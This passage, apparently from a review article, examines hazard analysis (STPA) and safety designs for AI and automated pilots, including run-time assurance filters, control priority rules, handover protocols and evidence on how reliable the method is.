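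Bowers and Thomas write that the design was already fixed when the team made its findings, so some issues needed "band-aids". They add that changes to test procedures tend to be heavy-handed. For instance, testers could make up for weak limiters by having the remote pilot disable the agent at the first unusual movement, which would protect the aircraft but also end many harmless tests. Bowers and Thomas recommend using STPA during design instead.

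McCafferty and Bumgardner had the same experience. Their team examined 33 control actions and found 73 unsafe control actions. The aircraft's configuration was already fixed, so the remedies were mostly procedures, though the team could still make small changes to the operators' displays. The team also dropped any unsafe action that could occur only after another unsafe action or several failures. This saved time but could easily exclude the combinations that STPA-Teaming is meant to find.

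Bowers and Thomas conclude that the sandbox was "effective but imperfect" and that STPA found new hazards and gaps. They had no comparison group, and experienced testers might have noticed the ambiguous mode display without STPA. McCafferty and Bumgardner compare STPA with the usual test hazard analysis in general terms. They judge that STPA takes significantly more time but is likely to identify more risks. They spent 10 to 15 hours reading and watching tutorials before they felt comfortable with it.

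The successful flight adds little evidence either way. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's announcement, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the Air Force, said the mission "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". But a flight tests a safeguard only when the safeguard has to act, and the announcement mentions no such occasion. Even if nothing went wrong during the three-hour flight, that would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of one failure an hour.

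### AI pilots in late 2026

AI agents have since flown several other military aircraft, and the crewed ones keep a human pilot in the cockpit. DARPA (2026), the US military's advanced research agency, announced in July that an agent was flying an F-16 converted under the VENOM programme. This F-16 is a standard fighter with an added kit and unchanged core software, unlike the X-62, which is one of a kind. The pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. The XQ-58A findings raise the question of whether the switch position always matches who is flying.

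In tests during April 2026, an agent steered the X-62 towards another jet using live data from an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* adds that the Air Force installed another supplier's agent and tested "enhanced safety rules" that keep the aircraft within limits set by the user. Such limits would offer the flexibility that the XQ-58A's disable function lacked.

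Sweden has flown AI agents on the Gripen E fighter. *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter* (Taylor, 2025) describes flights in May and June 2025 in which an agent called Centaur manoeuvred and issued fire commands against a second Gripen with a human pilot. A safety pilot was on board to take over. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that Saab, the Gripen's manufacturer, has since flown its own agent. Saab says safety and control were part of development from the start, but this is a statement of intent, not a safety analysis.

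The US Air Force plans to fly uncrewed fighters, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, alongside crewed ones. Its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* announces production contracts for two models, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, with more than 150 aircraft planned by the end of the decade. Human operators keep control of the weapons. In July 2026 an FQ-44 prototype fired a live missile at a simulated target after a person authorised the shot, according to *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026) on the investors' site Primary Ignition.

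The Air Force is buying the aircraft separately from the software that flies these missions. Six companies may supply the software, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. A common architecture should let any of their products run on different aircraft. Separate development of aircraft and agent, which was one of the XQ-58A team's reasons for caution, is now purchasing policy. It lets the Air Force replace poor software without replacing the aircraft, but six suppliers and two aircraft make 12 possible pairings, and analysts would ideally examine each one.

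The black-box approach could reduce that work. If all six products send the same commands through the same interface, one analysis of each aircraft's limiters and disable function could cover all six. The handover would still need checking for each product, because one supplier's agent might request control immediately and another's only after loading its task. "Autonomy mode on" could then mean something different after a software purchase, even though the display stayed the same.

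The older kind of automation still needs attention too. An FQ-42 prototype, the YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026, injuring nobody. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the manufacturer traced the cause to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and that flights resumed after software changes. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes the autopilot as newly designed for the prototype. Analysts who treated only the mission software as untrustworthy could miss an error like this one, which was in the autopilot's assumptions about its own aircraft.

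### What safety work is public

The announcements about VENOM, the Gripen and the new uncrewed fighters contain no hazard analysis, so outsiders cannot check whether the XQ-58A's problems have recurred. Such analysis may still have been done, since militaries have reasons to keep it private.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) predates the XQ-58A flight. It applied STPA to a hypothetical test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A run-time assurance system would change the network's commands when necessary to avoid a collision or keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. The test aircraft would also have its own safety trips and a pilot on board.

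Hobbs and colleagues did the analysis to set requirements before anyone built the system, as Bowers and Thomas recommend. They also made the problem easier than it would be in service. The flights would be in daylight and good weather, with the leader flying a planned manoeuvre and only a photography aircraft nearby. If another aircraft came close, the safety pilot would take control. These conditions are reasonable for a first test, but they exclude much of the coordination a wingman would need in combat.

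Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, have since flown a safety filter on the X-62. The filter predicts whether the aircraft could still return to safe flight, and gradually takes over as the margin shrinks. It can therefore respond to a dangerous combination of individually permitted commands, unlike the XQ-58A's limiters, which checked the size of each command. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within its limits on g-load, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to exceed them.

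That pilot was a human, not an AI agent. A person trying to defeat the filter is a fairly good substitute for a black box that might do anything, and probably a tougher test than a well-behaved agent. But software can reverse a command many times a second, faster than a person can move a stick, so the flights did not test some of the commands a black box could give.

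## Which designs prevent conflicts, and what hazards do they add?

The safety filter on the X-62 corrected commands only when they became dangerous. Designers can also prevent conflicts by giving each job to only one controller, by ranking the controllers, or by regulating how authority passes between them. Each of these designs adds a rule, a message or another controller to the aircraft, and that addition can create new hazards.

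### Giving each job to one controller

R and A could not send opposing commands if only one of them could command height. In *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an STPA-Based Approach*, Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025) make this kind of decision while an aircraft is still a concept. They use STPA to derive the control responsibilities an advanced rotorcraft needs to operate safely, then compare the benefits and drawbacks of different ways to divide them between the pilot and the automation. An earlier MIT thesis, *A Top-Down, Safety-Driven Approach to Architecture Development for Complex Systems*, presents a similar architecture for a pilot and an automated flight controller on medical evacuation flights in poor visibility.

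*A Safety-Driven Framework for Developing System Architectures* (Poh, 2025) works through the steps for air traffic management over a city. The analysis starts from an unsafe control action: the traffic management system does not coordinate two aircraft that are about to collide. In one scenario, the system has received feedback about the conflict but is busy with other conflicts. The resulting requirements are that the system must resolve any conflict it identifies and must admit only as many aircraft as it can manage.

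Poh first turns the requirements into five responsibilities, such as preventing conflicts, generating alternative trajectories and controlling access to the airspace, and then assigns them. In the centralised option, the traffic manager has all five. In the decentralised option, the aircraft prevent conflicts and the manager keeps the other four.

To compare the options, Poh applies STPA to each and merges the resulting scenarios into one list. A scenario that occurs in every option is no help in choosing between them, while one that occurs in only some of them points to a real difference. For height on the invented aircraft, the comparison might look like this:

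| Scenario | R and A both command height | Only A commands height, and R sends it requests | Only P commands height, on advice from R and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| R's descent cancels A's climb | Yes | No | No |
| A turns down a descent that R needs to save charge | No | Yes | No |
| A warning about traffic waits while P talks on the radio | No | No | Yes |
| False traffic data lead to a bad choice of height | Yes | Yes | Yes |

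Giving A sole command removes the original conflict but makes A responsible for a battery it has no data about. Engineers could fix that by sending A the battery state. The problem in the last row occurs in all three options, so A's traffic data need a separate check.

Poh found 19 benefits and drawbacks of the centralised and decentralised options, compared with 9 in two earlier publications. The largest difference was in feedback and other inputs, where Poh found five and the earlier work none. Both found three on the path that carries commands to the aircraft. The comparison suggests that STPA directs attention to what each controller can observe, which other designers may overlook. But the comparison is one case study by the method's developer, and identifying more benefits and drawbacks doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice.

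Engineers who choose a design early also have little information to go on. Poh warns in *A Systems-Theoretic Framework For Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures* that an architecture can become flawed when its assumptions stop holding, and adds a procedure for recording those assumptions and checking them in service. Suppose engineers let only P command height because they expect one traffic warning per flight. If the airline later moves the aircraft to a busier city, P might get ten, and the reason for giving P the job would no longer hold even though the equipment was the same.

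### Deciding in advance whose command wins

Designers may still want two controllers to be able to give the same command, for example so that P can take over from A, but they then need a rule for conflicts. In a fixed ranking, the flight control system follows only the highest-ranking controller that is giving a command. If R ranks last, A's climb always prevails over R's descent, but it is harder to decide whether P or A should rank higher.

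Three possible rules are that P always has priority, that A always has priority, and that P has priority until A predicts a collision within 20 seconds, after which A has priority.

| What happens | P always wins | A always wins | A wins in the last 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P descends towards traffic that only A has detected | Too close to the traffic | Safe | Safe, if 20 seconds is long enough |
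| P climbs to clear a hill, and A commands a descent to avoid an aircraft that does not exist | Safe | Too close to the ground | Possibly too close to the ground |
| P leans on the stick by accident while A is avoiding traffic | A's manoeuvre stops | Safe | A's manoeuvre may start late |

A fixed priority rule is dangerous if it favors the pilot when the pilot lacks information, or the automation when its information is false. Engineers can estimate which happens more often, but any fixed rule will still be wrong on some flights.

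The time-based rule is a compromise, and its result depends heavily on the threshold. In the first row, suppose the traffic is 40 seconds away at 2,500 feet, and P is descending from 3,000 feet at 1,000 feet per minute. With a threshold of 20 seconds, A can act when the aircraft reaches about 2,670 feet. If A then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, it gains 500 feet in the remaining 20 seconds and passes about 670 feet above the traffic. With a threshold of 10 seconds, P would reach 2,500 feet before A could act, and A would gain only 250 feet. A longer threshold helps here but does more harm in the second row, because A's mistaken descent loses 500 feet in 20 seconds and 1,000 feet in 40.

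The rule also needs an estimate of the time left:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft 2 nautical miles apart and closing at 360 knots will meet in 20 seconds. If A overestimates the closing speed by 10%, it takes priority at 2.2 nautical miles, when 22 seconds remain. That error is harmless by itself, but if the estimate fluctuates, priority could pass back and forth between P and A several times within a few seconds. Engineers can prevent this by letting A keep priority until the traffic has passed. But if A has detected an aircraft that isn't there, P can't regain priority until that aircraft would have passed.

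Slow encounters cause a different problem. Two aircraft on nearly parallel paths might be 0.2 nautical miles (about 370 metres) apart and closing at 12 knots. The formula gives 60 seconds, so P still has priority, although a small turn by either aircraft could bring them together much sooner. A minimum distance would cover this case, but each added rule makes it harder for P to predict who has priority, and P has to know that before deciding whether to act.

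The Überlingen collision is strong evidence that having no clear ranking is dangerous, but much weaker evidence about who should come first, since the TCAS instructions there happened to be right. Airline pilots now have to follow TCAS over air traffic control, but on most airliners a pilot still flies the manoeuvre and can refuse an instruction that is plainly wrong. Giving A direct control would save the seconds a pilot takes to respond, but would remove the pilot's chance to refuse a wrong instruction.

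### Correcting a command before it takes effect

Run-time assurance overrides dangerous commands without ranking the controllers. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues analyse, a filter checks a controller's command, passes it on unchanged if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes the nearest safe command. Other versions switch to a prepared escape manoeuvre, and some of these keep control until the aircraft meets a set condition. The filter usually intervenes more smoothly because it changes the command only as much as necessary.

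The filter needs a mathematical definition of "safe". Engineers write a function h(x) of the aircraft's state x, which includes such things as its position and speed. The function is zero or positive when the state is safe, and the states where this holds form the safe set. A control barrier function is an h for which some available command can always satisfy this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

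Here α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The condition allows h to fall quickly far inside the safe set but only slowly near the edge. At the edge h cannot fall, so the aircraft cannot leave the set.

Suppose a filter has to keep the invented aircraft above 2,500 feet. If the aircraft could change its vertical speed instantly, h could simply be its height above 2,500 feet, and the rate of change of h would be its rate of climb. Engineers choose α(h) = 3h, measuring height in feet and time in minutes. The aircraft may then descend at up to 3h feet per minute. R commands a steady descent of 900 feet per minute:

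| Height | h | Fastest descent allowed | Descent the filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 feet | 500 | 1,500 feet per minute | 900, unchanged |
| 2,800 feet | 300 | 900 feet per minute | 900, unchanged |
| 2,700 feet | 200 | 600 feet per minute | 600 |
| 2,600 feet | 100 | 300 feet per minute | 300 |
| 2,500 feet | 0 | None | 0, level flight |

Below 2,800 feet, R's command no longer has its full effect. The aircraft's height above 2,500 feet shrinks by about 63% every 20 seconds, so it approaches 2,500 feet without going below it. If a gust pushed the aircraft 50 feet below that limit, h would be −50, and the condition would require a climb of at least 150 feet per minute.

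A real aircraft takes time to change its vertical speed, so it can be in a position that looks safe and still be unable to avoid the hazard. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman at exactly the minimum distance from its leader but closing too fast to stop. Suppose the invented aircraft is 30 feet above its limit, descending at 20 feet per second, and can slow its descent by 5 feet per second every second. It needs 4 seconds and 40 feet to level off, so it will break the limit by 10 feet whatever anyone commands. Engineers therefore have to define h as the height above the limit minus the stopping distance, which here gives h = 30 − 40 = −10. The filter would have started to act earlier, while h was still positive.

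When there are several limits, the filter looks for the command closest to the original that satisfies all of their conditions. Sometimes no such command exists. For example, rising ground might require a climb of at least 600 feet per minute while traffic above allows at most 400. The guarantee then fails, so the engineers need a plan for that case.

Separate filters for R and A could miss an unsafe combination, as the XQ-58A's limiters did, but a single filter that checks the commands after the flight control system combines them would catch it. Engineers would then have to decide whether P's stick commands also go through the filter. If they do, a filter with a wrong terrain map could stop P from descending to a runway, but if they don't, the filter can't prevent P from flying the aircraft into the ground.

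### What STPA found about the filter

A filter that can change commands is itself a controller, and Hobbs and colleagues analysed it as one for their planned test of a wingman flown by a neural network. The network sends its command to the filter, and a control selector passes either the filter's output or the safety pilot's command to the aircraft. A separate envelope monitor checks speed, angles and loads, and signals the selector to switch to the pilot if any of them exceeds its limit.

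The safety pilot's request to take control also goes through the envelope monitor. Because the pilot is the last safeguard, an analyst would want to rule out a single fault that both keeps the monitor from detecting an exceeded limit and blocks the pilot's request. A separate switch from the pilot to the selector would be one remedy, although someone could operate it by accident.

Their requirements for the filter's output fall into four groups:

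- It must correct any command that would bring the wingman too close to another aircraft or out of the permitted area.
- Its own manoeuvres must stay within the limits of the aircraft and of the people on board.
- It must act only when necessary.
- If it fails, it must alert the pilot and send an error signal that gives the pilot control.

These requirements conflict with one another. A filter that acts early can correct gently but will make more unnecessary corrections, while one that acts late may need a turn so sharp that the envelope monitor disconnects the filter. Hobbs and colleagues leave designers to decide the acceptable rates of missed and unnecessary corrections and the size of the buffer between the filter's limits and the monitor's.

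The team also found a hazard in how people set up the filter. The pilot or test engineer may need to change the boundary of the permitted area during a flight. A careless change could put the aircraft outside the new boundary, or so close to it that no manoeuvre could keep it inside. After some debate, the team decided that the interface should check a new boundary and warn the pilot before sending it to the filter. They also recorded the assumption that the boundary would change only while the safety pilot was flying.

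A pilot could also expect too much of the filter. It enforces separation and the boundary but not the team's "soft" safety constraints, such as staying out of the turbulent air behind the leader or keeping the leader in sight. Crossing that air briefly may be harmless, but staying in it can damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. One requirement is therefore that the pilot must know the filter does not cover these constraints.

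The automatic handover after a failure is perhaps the hardest requirement to carry over to ordinary service. The pilot would most likely receive control during a complicated encounter, because that is when the filter is most likely to find no safe command. A safety pilot on a daytime test flight is watching for this, but P might be reading a chart. Several other requirements specify only that the crew must follow a contingency plan. The analysis is more useful for identifying where a plan is needed than for providing one, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that writing those plans is difficult.

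### A system that takes control to avoid the ground

US Air Force F-16s have carried a related safeguard, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to touch the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. It therefore switches to a prepared escape rather than filtering the pilot's commands.

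Its developers required the system first to do no harm, second not to impede the pilot, and third to prevent a collision. Hobbs and colleagues quote the first rule, that a recovery "shall not cause harm to pilot, aircraft, or components", and base one of their hazards on it. The second rule matters because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and might switch off a system that interrupted them, which would leave it unable to protect them.

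Auto GCAS avoids most conflicts with the pilot by waiting until almost the last moment to act. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the system mostly acts when the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. This is the same time-based priority rule with a very short threshold, which works because terrain doesn't move and the map is usually right. A has to predict what another pilot will do, so waiting that long would leave little room for error.

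By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving at least ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn in 2016 while the aircraft dived towards the ground. Such cases are better evidence than most simulations because it is fairly clear what would have happened otherwise. They show that a machine can safely overrule a pilot in a narrow situation with one obvious remedy, but not that this would work when two machines would apply different remedies.

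An aircraft with a second system of this kind could have that disagreement. For example, Auto GCAS might command a pull-up because of a ridge while a system for avoiding other aircraft commanded a descent. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight test called Have Raider, in which an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft only recorded when it would have taken over, and the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding collisions. This is a sensible way to count unnecessary interventions before giving a new safeguard any authority, but it can't show how the pilot would react to a real intervention.

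### Handing over control

Filters and rankings settle conflicts that have already begun, whereas a good handover can prevent some of them. When one human pilot passes the controls to another, both say so aloud, and the pilot who is flying does not let go until the other has taken over. P and R could follow a similar protocol for altitude:

1. P requests that R take over altitude, and continues to fly.
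2. R checks whether it can, and either accepts or refuses with a reason.
3. If R accepts, the flight control system switches from P's commands to R's in a single step.
4. The display shows that R has altitude, and P lets go of the stick.

This prevents a gap in which P has released the stick but R has not yet engaged. It also prevents an overlap, because the flight control system follows only one of them at a time. The indication in step 4 should come from the flight control system, because that is where the switch happens. If R's acceptance turned on the light directly, the message could reach the display but not the flight control system, and P would be relying on a controller that had no effect. The XQ-58A's "autonomy mode" display had a similar ambiguity.

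The exchange takes several seconds, which does little harm when P is handing over in level flight. But P can't wait for R's permission to avoid a flock of birds, so P needs to be able to take control back at once. That makes accidental takeovers possible, and it can be unclear which commands P has taken over. If P moves the stick to change height, R may still be controlling the heading or speed, so the display should list who controls each command.

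A handover in the other direction is harder. If R can no longer hold altitude, it has to request that P take over and keep flying until P accepts. P might not respond, so R also needs a safe fallback, such as levelling off, though that would be a poor choice near a hill. Even when a protocol makes clear who has control, that controller may be unable to use it.

### A non-pilot and an automated pilot

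*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes a Georgia Tech experiment that tested several ways for a person and an automated pilot to share decisions about a route. In a simulated cabin, the two searched a coastline for armed ships, and the aircraft took damage whenever it entered the range of an enemy ship's weapons. Thirty people completed the study. The researchers analysed data from 27 of them, of whom 22 had no flight experience and only one had a licence.

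Each participant flew with four versions of the automated pilot, at low and high workload, in a balanced order. The low workload setting had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and the high setting had 20 ships at 15 knots and a more complicated search pattern. This gave 216 runs.

| Version | How the person could change the route | A notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Click on a point, and the aircraft goes there | Lowest average frustration, by a slight margin |
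| Collaborative | Request a point, which the machine may refuse | Highest frustration |
| Collision avoidance | Click on a point, and the aircraft goes there while avoiding ships | Lowest average mental demand |
| Search optimisation | Ask for a new search pattern, then accept it, refuse it or ask for another | Best awareness of the situation at high workload |

The collaborative version is closest to the handover protocol. When it could not carry out a request, it displayed an alert and continued on its own route without explaining why. Participants said this lack of explanation was the main source of their frustration, and the difference in frustration between the versions was statistically significant (p = 0.0005). This supports requiring R to give a reason, such as "not enough charge to climb", whenever it refuses.

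Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that sharing authority without explanation also reduces awareness and perceived performance, but their results don't clearly show this. On average, participants rated their own performance highest with the collaborative version, and at low workload their awareness was best with it too. Being refused may annoy people but still keep them involved.

The collision-avoidance version used control barrier functions, with one barrier around each ship's weapons range. The same group's *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* compares it with the waypoint version. At low workload, damage was low with both versions. At high workload, damage rose with the waypoint version and mostly stayed low with collision avoidance, although missions took longer. The researchers combined damage and mission time into one score from 0 to 1. At high workload,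 the middle half of the scores spanned 0.163 with the waypoint version and 0.057 with collision avoidance.

The narrower range, which Agbeyibor and colleagues interpret as more predictable performance, covers only the middle half of the runs and leaves out the worst ones, which matter most for safety. Their plot of damage for collision avoidance at high workload shows five outliers that came from failures of the barrier functions, and omits another five extreme values. Ten such values are a lot for an experiment with 27 people. The score also gives damage and time equal weight, so a run with no damage and the longest time would score the same as one with the most damage and no time.

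As described earlier, the barrier functions failed when there were many ships because the filter sometimes could not find a command that satisfied every condition. The automated pilot gave no warning and continued into the weapons range, where the aircraft took damage unless the participant noticed and redirected it. Participants who experienced a failure said they trusted the system less. An alarm when the filter found no solution would have been a simple improvement, since the software could detect this immediately. An earlier alarm, as the remaining options narrowed, would have been better because it would have left time to act.

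Participants also seemed less aware of the situation with collision avoidance. At high workload, 70.3% answered a question about the scenario correctly after flying with the waypoint version, compared with 44.4% after collision avoidance. This difference may not mean that the safeguard made people less attentive, because there was only one question per run and the questions apparently differed. In the examples Agbeyibor and colleagues give, participants were asked how many red ships had appeared after the waypoint run, and which quarter of the search area was emptiest after the collision-avoidance run. The second question may have been harder. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control display just as much with either version, but people can look at a display without taking in what it shows.

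Several participants also complained that the aircraft did not turn immediately on command. The simulated aircraft could not turn that quickly, but the display drew a straight line to the new point instead of the curve the aircraft would fly. Showing the curve would have let them see that the machine had accepted the command and what it would do next. P would benefit from the same information about R and A, since a light labeled "A has altitude" does not show whether A is about to climb or descend.

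The search-optimisation version left participants a decision but gave the detailed work to the machine, and their awareness at high workload was best with this version. The difference in questions makes this result uncertain too, but it agrees with an older experiment on pilots. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) found that pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer located and identified a target and they kept control of weapon release than under full automation. On the invented aircraft, R could propose altitude changes for P to accept or refuse, because saving charge can usually wait a few seconds. A could not always wait for P's answer, so it would need permission to act alone in an urgent encounter and a display that alerted P as soon as it did.

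## How far can such a hazard analysis be trusted?

Engineers who let A climb without waiting for P would base that decision largely on a hazard analysis. If the analysts missed a scenario, the aircraft would go into service with the flaw.

With STPA, analysts can start while a design is only a concept and can put people and software in one model. They have also found causes that earlier analyses of the same systems missed. It would be stronger evidence for STPA if analysts predicted a flaw that later appeared in service. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes such a case. Analysts at Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an engine control system that had already passed the standard reviews and flown for two years. They found one potentially catastrophic failure scenario and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. Meanwhile,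 the FAA approved systems with the same purpose on other aircraft without STPA. Twice, such a system shut down both engines in service. Thomas and Van Houdt write that both events happened as the Rolls-Royce analysis had predicted, and that the eventual fixes matched its recommendations.

The order of events makes this hard to dismiss as hindsight. But it is one case, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. The account also leaves out how many of the 30 other causes ever led to trouble.

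### The regulators' evaluation

Thomas and Van Houdt's report mainly describes a joint evaluation of STPA sponsored by the FAA. About 20 FAA specialists took part, along with experts from the European regulator EASA, the Brazilian regulator ANAC, the UN aviation agency ICAO, and NASA. More than 80% of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

Early participants listed the questions that a new method should answer. The group then learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed in the standard way. Those earlier teams did not know what problems had since appeared in service, and the participants learned of them only after doing their own analyses. The participants then compared the results and answered a survey.

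More than two-thirds of those who answered each survey question agreed with it. All respondents said STPA was a stronger way to identify assumptions about people and automation. Most thought it would catch the problems behind the 737 MAX accidents more reliably than current practice, although some had missed part of the discussion of those accidents. Participants also reported finding safety-critical flaws that professional teams had overlooked. They recommended more training for regulators, trial projects with manufacturers, and the inclusion of STPA in standard safety assessments.

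Hiding the known problems was good design, because nobody could work backwards from them. But the published results are mostly opinions. Thomas and Van Houdt don't report how many of the known flaws the participants found, how many they missed, or how many of their warnings were false alarms. Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. The findings are the participants' own and don't represent the position of any agency.

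The choice of systems also favoured STPA. Their known problems included flaws that the standard methods had missed, and STPA could not do worse than those methods on these flaws. A balanced test would add flaws that the standard methods had caught, to see whether people using STPA would catch them too.

### Who makes the comparisons?

Other comparisons have similar weaknesses. Thomas and Van Houdt list 60 published evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation. Almost all are favourable, and most come from workshops devoted to STAMP and STPA. A company that tried the method and abandoned it would have had little reason to present there.

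They also give figures for Johnson's comparison of STPA-Coordination with a functional hazard analysis of uncrewed aircraft. The functional hazard analysis did not cover five of the nine types of unsafe coordination at all, and those five contained about 45% of the known hazardous scenarios. It apparently missed 55% of the scenarios in the other four types. Overall, it therefore missed about three-quarters:

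0.45 + (0.55 × 0.55) ≈ 0.75

But the known scenarios were the ones the STPA analysts had found, so STPA automatically scores 100% on that measure, and a hazard that only the other team found would not count.

In a fairer comparison from 2020, separate teams of professionals applied STPA, fault tree analysis, and failure modes and effects analysis to the same cooling system, without knowing about its accidents. Only the STPA team found the design flaws behind those accidents. This is good evidence, though it covers only one system and comes from Thomas.

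### Would another team find the same things?

The results of STPA also depend on who does the work. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend a facilitator with years of experience on large projects, and warn that teams without a qualified one have limited success. The advice is probably sound, but it makes the method hard to test, because supporters can blame a poor result on the facilitator. Any hazard analysis needs competent people. In a later study of the Rolls-Royce system, practitioners with standard STPA training consistently found the system's flaws, so the method does not seem to depend on a few exceptional analysts.

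Thomas has tried to reduce the variation with a formal way of building scenarios. The analyst sorts the possible explanations for an unsafe control action into four classes, according to where in the control loop the problem arises. Suppose that engineers have given R traffic data, and the unsafe action is that R commands a descent when another aircraft is just below:

| Where the problem arises | What happens | A possible cause |
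|---|---|---|
| The controller | R's data correctly show the traffic, but R commands a descent | R's training put too much weight on battery charge |
| The feedback | The traffic is there, but R's data do not show it | The other aircraft's signal is too weak |
| The path of the command | R does not command a descent, but the flight control system receives one | An earlier command from R arrives late |
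| The process | The flight control system receives no such command, but the aircraft descends anyway | It flies into sinking air |

For each class, the analyst looks for broad remedies before adding detail. The analyst can find causes by asking specialists, which took less than 15 minutes for one scenario in a real project. Working through a general model of a controller part by part is more rigorous.

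Two teams that use this approach will at least have the same four headings, and a reviewer can easily see if one is empty. But the teams may list different causes under each heading, and they may start from different diagrams. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, point out that the control structure reflects the analyst's perspective and affects the rest of the analysis. If one team draws the flight control system as a simple link and another draws it as a controller with its own rules, only the second team is likely to examine how that system combines commands from R and A.

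### Long lists

A thorough analysis can produce more results than a project can handle. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified 318 unsafe control actions in the planned operation of electric air taxis and ranked 110 of them as high priority.

Their ranking has two parts. The analysts multiply the severity of the worst outcome, from 1 to 20, by a number for the controller's place in the hierarchy, from 1 for the pilot to 6 for the regulator. Separately, specialists score each action on criteria such as how critical it is and how easily people would detect it. The analysts then use a computer to vary the specialists' scores at random by up to 10%, repeating this 1,000 times, and check whether the order changes.

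The first part can give odd results. An action by the pilot that kills everyone on board scores 20 × 1 = 20, while an action by the regulator that causes minor damage to the aircraft scores 5 × 6 = 30. El Badaoui and colleagues reason that a regulator's decision can affect many operators at once. That makes sense for their study of a whole transport operation, but it would be a poor rule for a study of one cockpit. The specialists' scores could still move the pilot's action up the list.

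The random variation tests only small disagreements. Most of the specialists' scores run from 1 to 3, so two specialists who differ by one point differ by much more than 10%. If all the specialists share a mistaken belief, varying their scores won't reveal it.

Ranking single actions is also risky when several controllers share authority. R's descent might rank low because it is usually harmless, and engineers might then postpone work on it even though it contributes to the conflict with A. Analysts would need to rank the unsafe combinations too, or at least keep any action that appears in a serious combination.

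### No probabilities

Because STPA does not estimate likelihood, engineers with a limited budget can't tell from the list whether to fix a weekly problem or one that might occur once in a century. Its supporters reply that a precise figure can give false confidence. Thomas imagines a safety assessment of the Mars Polar Lander which argues that three touchdown sensors would have to fail together to fool the software, with a probability of one in a billion. That figure would follow if each sensor failed independently one time in a thousand:

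0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

But the unfolding legs could trigger working sensors, so the calculation would be correct and have nothing to do with the accident.

This is a good argument against calculating probabilities too early, but not against calculating them at all. Once engineers know that unfolding legs can trigger the sensors, they can test how often it happens. The sensible order is to use STPA to find the scenarios, then estimate their likelihood wherever there is data. There may be little data for a learned controller such as A. Engineers could measure its error rate in a million simulated encounters, but that rate would hold only for real encounters that resemble the simulated ones.

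### How would anyone know what was missed?

No analyst can show that a list of hazards is complete. STPA-Teaming can cover every combination of the commands in the diagram, but not the commands of a controller that the analysts left out, such as a technician who can load a new route into R from the ground. Covering every circumstance is even harder. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, objects that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Thirty conditions that can each be true or false give more than a billion states. Grouping, as in STPA-Teaming, avoids most of this work but can hide important differences.

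Neogi and colleagues accept that no design process will identify every hazard in a complex system. They recommend preparing to recover from surprises and introducing new kinds of human–machine team in stages. Early flights could be used to fight wildfires or bring relief after hurricanes, where the benefits would better justify an unknown risk. Operators would collect data to catch problems before they caused losses.

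Analysts could at least estimate how many scenarios they have missed, by borrowing a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 60 scenarios, another independently finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it probably found about half of all scenarios, which suggests a total of about 100. Together the teams found 80, leaving about 20 undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because teams with the same training tend to find the same scenarios and miss the same ones.

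### Other ways to look for trouble

Some researchers start from ordinary work instead of dangerous commands. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), analysts describe each activity and how it depends on others for things like inputs, resources or timing. They then look for normal variations that could each be harmless alone but dangerous in combination. On the invented aircraft, R might revise its route slightly late, A might react slightly early, and P might be slow to read the display.

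In Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), analysts draw networks of tasks, information, and the people and machines involved, and can calculate which points are central. A network diagram would clearly show that any message between R and A has to go through P.

In *Teaming with industrial cobots*, Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues applied both methods and a STAMP control diagram to a robot that helps a worker drill holes. Its arm is mounted on a moving base. When the worker grips two handles to guide the arm, the robot also changes mode, which affects how the base moves. This change, which the worker might not notice, stood out in all three analyses. In the EAST network, managing the robot's modes had more outgoing links than any other task, so an error there could spread widely.

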